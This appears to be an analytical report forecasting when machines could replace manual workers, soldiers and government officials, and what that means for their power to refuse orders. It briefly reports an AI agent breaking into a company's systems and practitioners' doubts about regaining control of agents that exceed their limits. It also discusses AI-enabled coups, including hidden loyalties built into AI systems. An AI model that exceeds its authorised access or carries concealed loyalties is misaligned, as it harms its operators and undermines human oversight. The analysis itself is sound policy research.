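The US has about seven million laborers and movers, so seven million humanoids is a convenient target. Suppose that factories make 20,000 in the first year and that annual output doubles every year. Total output after *n* years is then

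20,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which reaches seven million after about eight and a half years. Starting from Denain and Rivière's figure of 16,000 in 2025 adds only about four months.

The doubling time matters far more. If output doubles every *d* years, it grows by a factor of *g* = 2^(1/d) each year, and the total after *n* years is

16,000 × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

The table counts from the start of 2025.

| Doubling time | Basis | Years to seven million | Date |
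|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoid production, 2022–2025 | 5.2 | early 2030 |
| 9 months | Slower pace Denain and Rivière assume by the end of 2027 | 7.0 | early 2032 |
| 1 year | Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy | 8.8 | late 2033 |
| 2 years | Illustration | 15.0 | early 2040 |
| 3 years | Average for all types of robot today | 20.5 | mid-2045 |

Denain and Rivière warn against relying on the six-month trend, because doubling is easy when output is tiny and most buyers don't yet need the robots to be useful.

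The robot totals behind these dates include robots that have since worn out. If robots last five years and output doubles every year, this hardly matters, because only about 3% of the total would have worn out. If output doubles every three years, the share is about 30%. The calculation also treats one robot as equal to one worker, but a robot might replace two or three people if it works through the night, or nobody if it is unreliable.

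A smooth curve also leaves out the time it takes to build factories. A new one takes six to nine months in China if money is no object, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the US takes six to ten months. The scarcest components are high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if no other industry bought any, today's supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

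Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, so that demand for them is almost unlimited. They consider producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If production then stopped growing, making seven million more would take between two and five years at the lower rates and about a year at the higher ones.

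In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robot production reaches 12 million a year by the end of 2028, two years earlier. That figure includes vehicles and specialized factory machines, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is still large. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help to build robots. The scenario depends on superintelligent management to make up the difference.

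The shortage of robots would delay the automation of some physical work more than others. Manufacturers already make about 16 million drones a year, and Ukraine has shown that they can increase output without large purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030. A shortage of humanoids could therefore protect the jobs of warehouse workers and infantry for years while doing little to protect those of drone pilots.

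### Would it take fifty years anyway?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that technologies such as domestic electrification and container shipping each took more than fifty years of large-scale deployment to reshape the world economy. He sees the same mistake in predictions that language models will replace office workers and humanoid robots will replace manual workers.

Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that people made all of those changes at human speed. In their scenario, AI converts factories about five times as fast as the US did in the Second World War, supervising every worker and calling every supplier. They cite as partial support a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data center in about a tenth of the usual time, though they discount it heavily. The war is the better precedent. According to Denain and Rivière, annual US production of fighter planes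 had been growing by a factor of 1.25 and then grew by a factor of 2.8. But even with wartime urgency and government money, the US took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

A stronger reply is that a robot economy can grow alongside the old one without reshaping it. Owners had to redesign old factories for electric power, but new factories in a special zone have no routines to change, and existing firms outside it, such as insurers, can carry on as before. If the zones began at 1% of the size of the human economy and doubled every year, they would overtake it in about seven years.

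That reply only works if governments allow it. Regulators could refuse to waive the rules, or voters could demand that they refuse. Even in the race ending, new medicines move through the US drug regulator at a pace the AI would consider painfully slow. Binder's answer, as Forethought summarizes it, is that competition makes restraint unstable. This is convincing for weapons factories but much less so for home care or benefit claims, where no rival gains a military advantage if a country keeps its human staff.

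Gradualists also point to the limits of raw materials and experience. Binder doesn't consider raw materials a hard barrier, and in *AI 2027* robots open new mines once the old ones can't keep up. Experience is a more serious limit, because even a very intelligent designer has to see how a robot's joints fail in use. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot as human engineers do, and production doubled every year, AI would have a head start of a little over three years. After that, progress would again depend on how fast factories could make robots to learn from.

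Governments could also slow AI development itself. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and others had proposed a deal between the major powers to avoid a race to superintelligence. The deal would include a verified slowdown by the US and China and spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Larsen still thinks the world is on course for the fast version. Under such a deal, the time between automating one domain and another would depend largely on what governments permitted, and they might allow AI in insurance offices years before they allowed it to command troops.

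## Forecasts and scenarios for the military: ahead of the economy or behind it

Governments could instead automate their armies before most of the economy. Some people expect this because of arms races, while others doubt it because machines perform badly against an enemy who is trying to confuse them. They could both be right, because an army does many kinds of work. For example, an army that lets drones pick their own targets may still need thousands of people to fuel and repair them.

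### Four kinds of military work

Machines can take over selecting and striking targets, which is the drone pilot's job. They can also take over supply and maintenance, such as driving trucks and repairing engines, or planning and command, including the intelligence analysis that plans depend on. Or they can replace so many soldiers that a government could fight a war or hold a city with almost none.

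Soldiers' leverage over their government depends mostly on whether machines can replace soldiers as a whole. If machines replace only the drone pilots, a government that wants to break up a demonstration still needs infantry who are willing to do it. A forecast of when drones will become autonomous is therefore a poor guide to when a government could do without its soldiers' consent.

### What national-security practitioners expect

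The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed the people who would have to make decisions about military AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and received 111 complete responses between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Most respondents (87%) had served in the US government, and nearly half of those had worked in the Defense Department. The sample probably leans toward people who already think AI is important, since 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

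The respondents' median date for an "AGI-like" system, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain, was 2032, and 80% expected one by 2035. The median for a system far beyond human level was 2038, though twenty of them said it would never come.

The practitioners' date of 2032 and the AI researchers' date of 2042 for HLMI are both forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The survey gives no date for when an army would use it, so the gap does not show that the military is ten years ahead. It reflects differences in who was asked, how the questions were worded and when people answered. Some practitioners also struggled with the format, which asked for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Seventeen gave years in an impossible order, and two more gave them exactly backwards.

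The survey is more useful on which military work would suit AI. Asked where AI offers the military the most, 73% of respondents chose cyber defense and 61% chose intelligence analysis. They also divided 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with another technology. Software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, while the other five, including robotics and autonomous weapons, averaged just under 16 each. Practitioners seem to see the best early uses in military desk work, as economists expect office work to change before manual work.

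In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, another US think tank, surveyed a broader group of 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries, about three-quarters of them over 50 (Atlantic Council, *Global Foresight 2036*, 2026). Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report in *Welcome to 2036* that 58% of the respondents expect artificial general intelligence by 2036. This figure is a share of people, not a probability. If those who agreed thought it more likely than not, the median respondent's even-odds date is 2036 or earlier, but the figure doesn't show how much earlier. The forecast is also about the technology and doesn't include a date for automating an army.

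### A near-certain forecast

The most definite military forecast comes from *Future Dynamics of Warfare* (Bell, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a student project by five officers taking a master's degree at the US Army War College. They put the chance that nations will use lethal autonomous weapons in combat by 2035 at 86% to 99%, and the chance that drone swarms will disrupt enemy forces more effectively by then at 56% to 70%. The Defense Department hosts the paper, with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the department's views.

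The paper describes the use of these weapons as "certain" in a heading but "almost certain" in the text. The percentages come from a standard list that assigns a range to each expression of likelihood, so they reflect the officers' judgment, not a calculation.

The forecast is also less informative than it looks. Bell and colleagues mention that someone used a lethal autonomous weapon, unsuccessfully, in Libya in 2020. If that counts, the event happened four years before they forecast it. It would be more useful to forecast what share of strikes will take place without anyone approving the target.

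Their paper includes a ten-level scale of automation that helps show when a drone pilot would lose the power to refuse. The last column below applies the scale to a pilot who objects to a strike after the drone is in the air.

| Level | What the machine does | Can the pilot stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Yes |
| 2–4 | Offers options, or suggests one | Yes |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the pilot approves | Yes |
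| 6 | Gives the pilot a limited time to veto | Only by acting in time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the pilot | No |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the pilot only if asked or if it decides to | No |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the pilot | No |

Bell and colleagues suggest that nations may class levels 2 to 8 as semi-autonomous, because a person can still be involved. But by level 7 the pilot learns of the strike only afterwards. An army could therefore remove the pilot's power to refuse a strike while using only weapons it calls semi-autonomous. The pilot could still refuse to launch the drone, but a commander needs only one willing person to launch it.

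### How much the forecasts cover

Secrecy makes military forecasts hard to check. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes a question on whether the US or China will have put a neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028. The organizers would settle it using whatever is public by 2038, presumably allowing ten extra years because neither country is likely to announce such a step. Forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, can check their predictions about lawyers or janitors against official employment figures.

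The table sorts these sources by the kind of work they cover. A dash means that a search found nothing.

| Kind of work | Forecast or question with a date | Views without a date |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting and striking targets | Autonomous weapons used in combat by 2035: 86–99% (Bell and colleagues) | 56% would make lethal force without human authorization a red line (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) |
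| Supply and maintenance | – | Practitioners see opportunities in logistics (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) |
| Planning and command | Neural networks in nuclear command before 2028 (Institute for Security and Technology) | 61% see intelligence analysis as a top opportunity (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) |
| Replacing soldiers as a body | – | – |

None of these four sources, therefore, gives a dated forecast for replacing soldiers as a whole. Four sources are a small sample, and such forecasts may exist elsewhere. The table leaves out the expert panel LEAP's survey wave on security and geopolitics, which may contain some. The Forecasting Research Institute ran that wave before its major-risks survey of May and June 2026.

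The closest forecasts address military automation only indirectly. In the latest survey round, AI researchers' date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 2098, which covers soldiers only because it covers every occupation. In the scenario *AI 2027*, American commanders accept taking people out of the decision loop in 2028, about a year before nearly all human work is obsolete.

### Why the military might go first

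The main reason to expect the military to lead is that falling behind a rival is more dangerous for an army than for a company. An army that adopts AI three years late may lose a war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument most fully in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Huge numbers of copies might then make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would bring superintelligence by the end of the decade.

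Aschenbrenner expected a country with superintelligence to use it to design weapons. He compared a lead of a year or two to the advantage the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He expected the US government to anticipate this and take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028.

He also gave a reason why the military might automate before the rest of the economy. Regulation might keep human lawyers and doctors in their jobs even after AI could do the work better, and people might resist the spread of robot factories. But competition between countries could force governments to lift such barriers for military production. In that case, insurers might still employ claims clerks when weapons factories no longer needed workers.

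The comparison with 1991 seems hasty, because the coalition had spent years building its aircraft and training their crews, while a country that has only designed a new weapon, however brilliant, still has to build it and train people to use it. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on factories expanding about as fast as research does. His expectation about the government has not come true yet, though its date has not passed. In mid-2026 the US government still relied on companies for its most capable models, and some practitioners in Tkeshelashvili's survey preferred sharing information with companies to starting a new "Manhattan Project".

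Large budgets could also put the military ahead, even if it has the same technology as civilian employers. HLMI and FAOL both require machines to be cheaper than workers, but the military might pay several times a pilot's salary for a machine that wins more often or spares the pilot's life. It could then adopt machines years before they met the cost standard in the civilian surveys.

Armies also tolerate losing equipment. Bell and colleagues point out that operators don't expect a cheap drone to last long. Suppose three in ten $500 drones hit their targets. Each hit then costs about $1,700, which may be a bargain if the target is a tank. By contrast, a program that settled only three in ten insurance claims correctly would be useless. The calculation leaves out what the other seven drones hit, which matters a lot if civilians are nearby.

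Finally, when a benefits agency automates its decisions, applicants will appeal and a court may get involved. An army can avoid much of that resistance by adopting a system in secret. Because of this secrecy, outside forecasters may be relying on outdated information about what an army has automated.

### Doing without soldiers' consent

Rulers may also want to automate their armies early because soldiers can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could let a small group seize power.

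1. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, and officials have to keep the state running afterwards. Any of them can refuse or warn others.
2. Once AI can do their work, the people behind a coup no longer need them.
3. Whoever controls the machines can decide whom they obey. A head of state might openly demand loyal systems, or a developer might hide a secret loyalty in them. A few people might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy or hacking.
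4. Military competition pushes governments to deploy such systems before they have good safeguards.
5. The machines don't have to outnumber the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out of the way.

Some invented numbers show how much the first two steps matter. Suppose a plot needs *n* people, and each has an independent probability *p* of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is

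(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, a plot that needs 100 people has about a 0.6% chance of succeeding. The chance rises to 60% if it needs ten people and 86% if it needs three. Real refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch what others do. If everyone expects everyone else to obey, a plot that needs many people could therefore have a higher chance of succeeding than the formula gives. Reducing the number of people needed would still usually help the plotters.

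The fifth step matters most for the order of automation. Soldiers could lose their leverage over a coup once machines can hold the capital, long before machines can replace the whole army. Even a full forecast of when machines will replace the army would then date this danger too late.

An automated battalion would still need people to recharge its batteries, replace its parts and supply its ammunition, so mechanics could have leverage after infantry had lost theirs. Davidson and his co-authors also propose that developers build military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. If that worked reliably, machines might protect a constitution better than frightened conscripts do. But the government buying the machines may not want them to refuse.

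### Why the military might go later

The most obvious reason for delay is that an enemy tries to make machines fail. Software that processes claims has to deal with some fraud, but a drone has to work while someone jams its signals or disguises its target. In their foreword to the practitioners' survey, the retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive Philip Reiner write that the algorithms in the Pentagon's first military AI projects failed where data was worst, testing was inadequate and the stakes were highest.

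Jamming can also speed up automation, because a drone that loses its radio link to the pilot can carry on only if it can choose its own target. Such attacks are therefore a reason to keep AI away from some decisions, such as whether a radar signal is a missile, but also a reason to put more AI into drones.

Testing is harder to speed up. Practitioners told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the government has no independent way to verify what an AI system will do before relying on it. When asked whether operators could regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48% said it depends entirely on the implementation, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that the survey closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into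 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Practitioners might be more wary if they answered now.

The Pentagon's practices add to the delay. Survey respondents said military data sits in separate systems that can't exchange it, partly because of classification. About a quarter of the comments on obstacles concerned slow procurement, and one respondent described almost no tolerance for failed programs. These obstacles weaken two of the arguments for a military lead. Secrecy makes adoption easier to hide, but it also keeps data away from the software that needs it. And an army willing to lose large numbers of drones may still not tolerate a failed drone program.

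Rules on human judgment could hold back automation even when the technology works. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive and to adopt frontier models faster. In its AI strategy, published that January, the department had already stated that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

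Practitioners favor firmer limits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 96% of them want people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56% chose lethal force without human authorization as a red line. Congress seems to have similar priorities. Several members proposed limits on autonomous weapons in 2026, and in July a Senate committee approved a narrower ban on AI in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Such a ban could prevent a catastrophe but would protect the leverage of very few people, since hardly any soldiers take part in a nuclear launch.

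International rules look weaker still, because the countries most able to automate their armies are the least likely to accept limits. According to Bell and colleagues, the great powers have declined to support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while countries with little ability to develop them overwhelmingly favor one.

The last reason for delay is that the military depends on civilian companies. It buys its AI models from the same few developers as everyone else, and its robots need many of the same chips and components. Its AI therefore can't be far more capable than that of civilian users, and any military lead would mostly have to be in adoption.

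Suppliers can also refuse military uses of their technology. In early 2026, contract negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous targeting and domestic surveillance. Bell and colleagues describe how SpaceX, which provided Ukraine with satellite internet, denied service for a drone attack on Russian ships. Automation may transfer some leverage from soldiers to the companies that supply the machines. A company's refusal is a less reliable check than soldiers' refusal, because a government may be able to replace a supplier more easily than an army.

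Dependence on civilian industry holds an army back when the product is scarce, as humanoid robots are, but helps it when the product is cheap and plentiful, as drones are. Many of the drones on today's battlefields are ordinary commercial models. Bell and colleagues estimate that Ukraine produced about 3,000 drones a day in 2024, supported by a $27 billion civilian market.

### What armies were doing by late 2026

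The evidence on weapons in use doesn't completely fit either case. Some armies have automated target selection faster than most offices have automated their work. According to Bell and colleagues, Israel went from identifying about 50 targets a year to more than 100 a day with two AI systems called Lavender and Gospel, roughly a 700-fold increase. An officer reviewing 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each. People may still approve every strike, but at that pace their approval could become a formality.

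Strikes that machines make without approval appear to be much less common, although the evidence is thin. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, an undated forum post, reports that Ukraine had not yet seen a fully autonomous battlefield, while its deputy prime minister said the country was striving for full autonomy. One practitioner in the 2026 survey warned that drone attacks on people in Ukraine would get much worse with lethal autonomous weapons, which suggests these were not yet widespread there. A search found no count of strikes made without approval, and armies have good reasons not to publish one.

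Whether a country is at war seems to matter more than whether the user is military. Bell and colleagues describe recent conflicts as a "sandbox" in which armies and companies try out immature technology with few restrictions. Armies at war can test a weapon against a real enemy within weeks, which avoids much of the delay of peacetime testing. Other countries can learn from the results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a July 2026 press investigation reporting that Russia offered China combat data from Ukraine in return for help with AI.

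This makes the order hard to forecast, because it depends on events that have little to do with AI. Suppose the military has an 80% chance of automating its pilots before insurers automate their clerks if there is a major war, and a 30% chance if there isn't. With a 40% chance of war, the overall chance that the military leads is

0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%

If the chance of war is 20%, the result falls to 40%. These numbers are invented, but many experts take the possibility of war seriously. In the Atlantic Council's survey, more than 40% of respondents expected another world war within ten years, and 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force.

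Automation of military planning and command seems roughly level with that of civilian office work, since staff officers and claims clerks can use the same language models. The order to adopt these models faster speeds up their use in the military, but scattered and classified data slows it down. Automation of ordinary supply work probably lags behind that of civilian logistics, because army trucks may come under fire. The main exception is supply by small drones, which armies at war can buy cheaply and accept losing.

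Replacing soldiers altogether is furthest off, mainly because humanoid robots are scarce. Occupying a hostile city will therefore probably still require soldiers, who could refuse, for years after machines have taken over much of the drone pilot's job. Machines may be able to guard a palace and a few government buildings sooner, since that would take far fewer robots, and this might be enough for a coup.

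## Forecasts and scenarios for government administration: ahead of the economy or behind it

Governments could automate their offices well after private firms do, or well before. Unlike an army or a firm, a benefits agency has no rival that can defeat it or put it out of business, so it can take ten weeks over every disability claim for years. But most of its work is paperwork, which AI handles well, and a single government contract can change how officials handle millions of cases.

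### What a benefits officer does all week

A benefits officer spends much of the week on routine processing, such as checking that forms are complete and filing them. The officer also drafts letters, and colleagues in the ministry draft briefings to advise a minister. Some claims call for discretion, for example when the rules don't settle whether an intermittent tremor counts as a disability. If the agency suspects fraud, someone has to enforce the rules by stopping a payment or demanding money back.

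These parts of the job give officials different amounts of leverage. Refusing to file forms would cause a backlog, while refusing to cut off a group of claimants would stop the policy itself. Discretionary decisions and enforcement therefore matter most to whether a government needs its officials' consent, but forecasters have said the least about them.

### How much of the paperwork machines could do

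The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, has published a detailed estimate for routine processing. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) lists 377 online services of the UK's central government, which together handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, many of them by number-plate cameras and insurers. The paper identifies 201 services in which an official has to decide something, and these account for about 143 million transactions.

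For each service, a team member read the public web page, followed the steps an applicant takes and inferred what officials must do in response, choosing from an international list of 193 tasks. The service's score is the share of its tasks that are routine:

score = routine tasks / all tasks

Following earlier work in labor economics, the team called a service highly automatable if it scored at least 0.75. Of the 201 services, 149 qualified, and they account for 84% of the transactions.

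The 84% is an estimate of feasibility with no date attached, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a disability benefit involves seven routine tasks and an eighth, deciding whether the applicant qualifies. It would score 7/8, or 0.875, and count as highly automatable, although the officer's leverage lies almost entirely in the eighth task. In practice, benefits were among the least automatable topics, along with childcare and national security, while every service of the agency that licenses drivers and vehicles counted as highly automatable.

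The 84% is a share of transactions, not of jobs. Straub and colleagues calculate that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work. The UK has about 500,000 civil servants, 55.7% of them in service delivery, so this would be about 0.4% of service delivery staff's time. Saving half an hour on each transaction would free only about 13%. The true figure could be higher, because the study counts new applications but leaves out work on existing ones. For one disability benefit, it includes some 444,000 new claims a year but not the work on almost 1.4 million claims already being paid.

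The team had no measure of how much the government had already automated, and it worked from web pages without help from the officials concerned. It also based its main score on the older idea that computers can do only routine work. When it looked separately at 20 services with low scores, it judged that generative AI had medium potential to help with 14 of them and high potential to help with one. Models have improved a lot since early 2024, so the score probably overstates how much of a barrier to automation the decision in the eighth task is now.

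### Official scenarios and targets for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five scenarios and rates each one separately for AI's capability and its adoption.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | How people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Widely, but often with limited access and autonomy |
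| Open Frontier | The same | More extensively, with considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Most tasks of a remote worker | People stay involved in most tasks, and public services change greatly |
| Transformation Economy | Most tasks of a remote worker, from 2029 | People drop out of most tasks, and many office workers lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2029 | Hastily, and AI gains significant control over critical systems |

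The first two scenarios share a level of capability but differ in adoption, and so do the next two. This separation is useful because most of the surveys discussed earlier cover only capability. In Slow Burn, adoption is concentrated in well-resourced firms in finance, technology and similar sectors, while public opposition deters some uses in health care, education and criminal justice. This implies that a claims clerk at a large insurer would feel the effects before a benefits officer. Augmented Growth implies no such order, since both the economy and public services change.

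The office gives no likelihoods. It also leaves out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. But how soon a benefits agency automates depends heavily on government policy, so the scenarios can't show whether the British state will be ahead of British firms in automation in 2030 or behind them.

International scenarios are less directly relevant to this question. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sets out four paths along which AI might advance or slow down. These scenarios describe technical progress, so they concern feasibility.

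A government's own target would be better evidence about adoption, because the government can act to meet it. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030 and to make Britain the fastest country in the G7 to adopt AI. The first aim concerns training and the second the whole economy, and neither commits a ministry to automating a service by a given year. A limited search found no such commitment from 2025 or 2026, though some governments may well have made one.

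Drafting and advice could change without any target. The Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, a post by a foresight lead in the UK's Cabinet Office, sketches three scenarios for government analysts over five years. A news story about a UK minister who used AI for policy advice partly prompted the post. A minister can use a chatbot without a tender or a change in the law, so this kind of adoption can start at the top of a ministry while the officers below still process claims by hand. In *AI 2027*, too, cabinet members consult AI long before it affects ordinary officials.

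None of these sources gives a date for the adoption of AI in discretionary decisions and enforcement. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) comes closest. It advises governments to plan for AI close to general human ability within the next decade, and for AI agents that take on many or most of the tasks people do on screens. Such AI would be able to do much of a benefits officer's work, including the harder decisions, by about 2035.

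### If the state falls behind

Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had earlier described a future in which government adapts too slowly to AI. In 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation published his essay series *AI and Leviathan*, named after Thomas Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The series assumes that the US government changes little or not at all while AI keeps improving. Hammond presents it as informed speculation and gives no probabilities.

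Hammond argues that governments often do certain jobs because people would find it too difficult or expensive to arrange the same thing privately. A passenger can't check a stranger's driving record before getting into a car, so cities license taxis. Ride-sharing apps made such checks easy through ratings and tracking, and in New York the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Competing companies took over much of the job of policing quality from a public commission. Hammond expects AI to make private arrangements easier in food inspection, schooling and the settling of disputes too.

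Private bodies also face fewer legal limits. In the second essay, Hammond imagines an almost perfect AI lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would protect an accused person from having to take the test in court, but an employer could secretly record a worker's face and run it, and a law against this would be very hard to enforce. Since companies would also adopt AI faster than agencies, he expects liberal governments to weaken relative to everyone else.

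| Years | Economy | Government and public functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | Firms automate data collection, compliance and make-work | Countries rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications infrastructure |
| 2028–2031 | AI matches people at most tasks, and office job losses mount | Congress panics, and its eventual reforms don't go far enough |
| 2032–2035 | Companies of three people are worth billions | Agencies enforce a sliver of their rules, tax audits collapse, and civil disputes move to private arbitration |
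| 2036–2039 | General-purpose robots spread to manual work | Families leave public schools, neighborhoods run their own surveillance, and contractors take over federal administration |
| 2040 onward | Some companies are as powerful as today's nation-states | Many cities become company towns, and the military deals mostly with threats at home |

On these dates, public functions start to fail roughly four years after office jobs do and about four years before robots arrive, so benefits officers would be affected after claims clerks but before warehouse workers. The timetable depends on a forecast by Epoch AI that human-level AI would be possible by 2029. If that date were later, the others would probably be later too.

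The taxi example supports only part of the argument. A company can profit from taking over taxi services because passengers pay for rides, but people who claim disability support pay nothing, and no company will support them unless somebody taxes other people to fund it. Private providers could take over regulation and policing as Hammond describes, at least for people who can afford them, but they can't take over redistribution. Tax revenue also falls in his scenario, as income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants make everyone's tax affairs harder to follow. Benefits officers might therefore keep their jobs but run out of money to pay claimants.

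The scenario is also mostly about the United States. Hammond expects countries with high public trust and ministerial government to reform their civil services in the early 2030s, while the same reforms stall in Washington. If he is right, whether administration lags behind the economy will depend on the country.

### If the state moves first

By 2025 Bullock and colleagues were treating a state that is too strong as just as dangerous as one that is too weak. They borrow a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally powerful. Outside the corridor lies either an absent Leviathan, too weak to keep order, or a despotic one that nobody can restrain. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock applies this to how fast governments adopt AI. If they adopt it too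 slowly, bad actors outmaneuver them, and if they adopt it too fast, with too few safeguards, they risk mass surveillance.

AI could lead to despotism, starting by making monitoring cheap. Police now usually look at camera footage only after somebody reports a crime, but an AI model could monitor every feed all the time. The government could then enforce existing laws more strictly and write rules about things it could never observe before.

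Strict enforcement changes what a law means in practice. Suppose a driver rolls through an empty junction 200 times a year instead of stopping, and an officer notices one time in a thousand. The driver gets a fine about every five years. If cameras record every instance, the driver gets 200 fines a year. Software has already faced similar enforcement. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that had learned rolling stops from human drivers. Bullock and colleagues point out that people would consider such enforcement draconian if it applied to them. They add that it might push legislators to repeal bad laws that people tolerate only because nobody enforces them.

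Researchers in public administration distinguish street-level bureaucracies, in which officials deal with people and use judgment, from system-level ones, in which software applies central rules to every case and few or no such officials remain. AI speeds up the shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy. Human officials bring a conscience and their own loyalties to the work, and Bullock and colleagues doubt that AI agents would reliably do the same. If the systems obey whoever controls them, and nobody has deliberately distributed that control, a handful of people end up making the decisions.

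Bullock and colleagues don't date any of this or compare it with the pace of the economy, but a state could plausibly reach that point while firms still need workers. Much of modern enforcement is desk work. A government can suspend a license, freeze a bank account or stop a benefit without robots, whereas employers can't replace electricians and warehouse workers until robots are good and plentiful. The electricians could still strike, but the government would have a good chance of learning who was organizing the strike before it began, and could freeze the organizers' accounts without asking any bank clerk or police officer to cooperate.

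There is some historical evidence that easier monitoring enlarges the state. Hammond cites a study by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. They compared places that railroads and the telegraph reached at different times, and found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. With AI, the government could instead extend its rules while employing fewer people, which is more worrying for anyone relying on officials as a check.

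In the absent Leviathan scenario, the state falls behind as others use the same technology. People could use AI to create false identities or financial arrangements too complex for a tax inspector, and billions of AI agents acting for their owners could produce more activity than any agency can follow. Digital payments have already made ordinary commerce easier for governments to see, while cryptocurrency has given money launderers new options. A state that falls behind may not stay behind, because governments that notice a threat to their authority will be tempted to clamp down, as Hammond wrote in 2023. The same country could therefore go through both scenarios, one after the other.

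### What actually slows an agency down

One argument for an early start is that governments have automated parts of enforcement for years without advanced AI. Agencies automate the cases that are easy to automate, which often include poor people's cases. The US tax agency's software opens audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, with no official involved at that stage. It selects these claimants because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. According to Bullock and colleagues, this partly explains why the agency audits them so often, which disproportionately affects Black single mothers. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a similar use of simple regressions in public agencies.

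More demanding uses of AI have been slower to arrive. By 2023 the US government had listed more than 1,000 uses of AI across its departments. Most produced or simplified data or supported a human decision, and Bullock and colleagues found no agents among them that did varied and complex work alone.

Hammond's list of American obstacles includes procurement, the recruitment of skilled staff, judicial review, protests by public-sector unions, and generations of accumulated procedures and old technology. The Government Office for Science adds legal liability, which affects firms too. All of this is plausible, but most of it is argument rather than measurement. Bullock and colleagues describe a more concrete case, a field evaluation in which a tax department used a model to find fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently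 because it had no clear process for acting on the results, a problem that better AI would not have solved.

Services also change quickly. Straub and colleagues could match only 118 of the 377 services to existing records of their volume, largely because the pandemic, Brexit and an overhaul of the welfare system had created or changed so many since 2017. Software built for one service may be out of date before it has paid for itself. Straub and colleagues recommend automating general procedures, such as verifying a document, that outlast any one service.

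How long these obstacles delay an agency depends on whether it has to deal with them one at a time. As an invented example, suppose AI can do the work of both the claims clerk and the benefits officer in 2030, and an insurer needs two years to adopt it. The agency needs two years to buy the system, three to replace its old computers and two to change the law. It finishes in 2037 if it does these in turn, five years after the insurer, or in 2033 if it does all three at once, one year after the insurer. A government that badly wanted to automate could probably remove most of the delay by doing them at once. The government Hammond describes could not, because unions, courts and the Senate can each block the next step.

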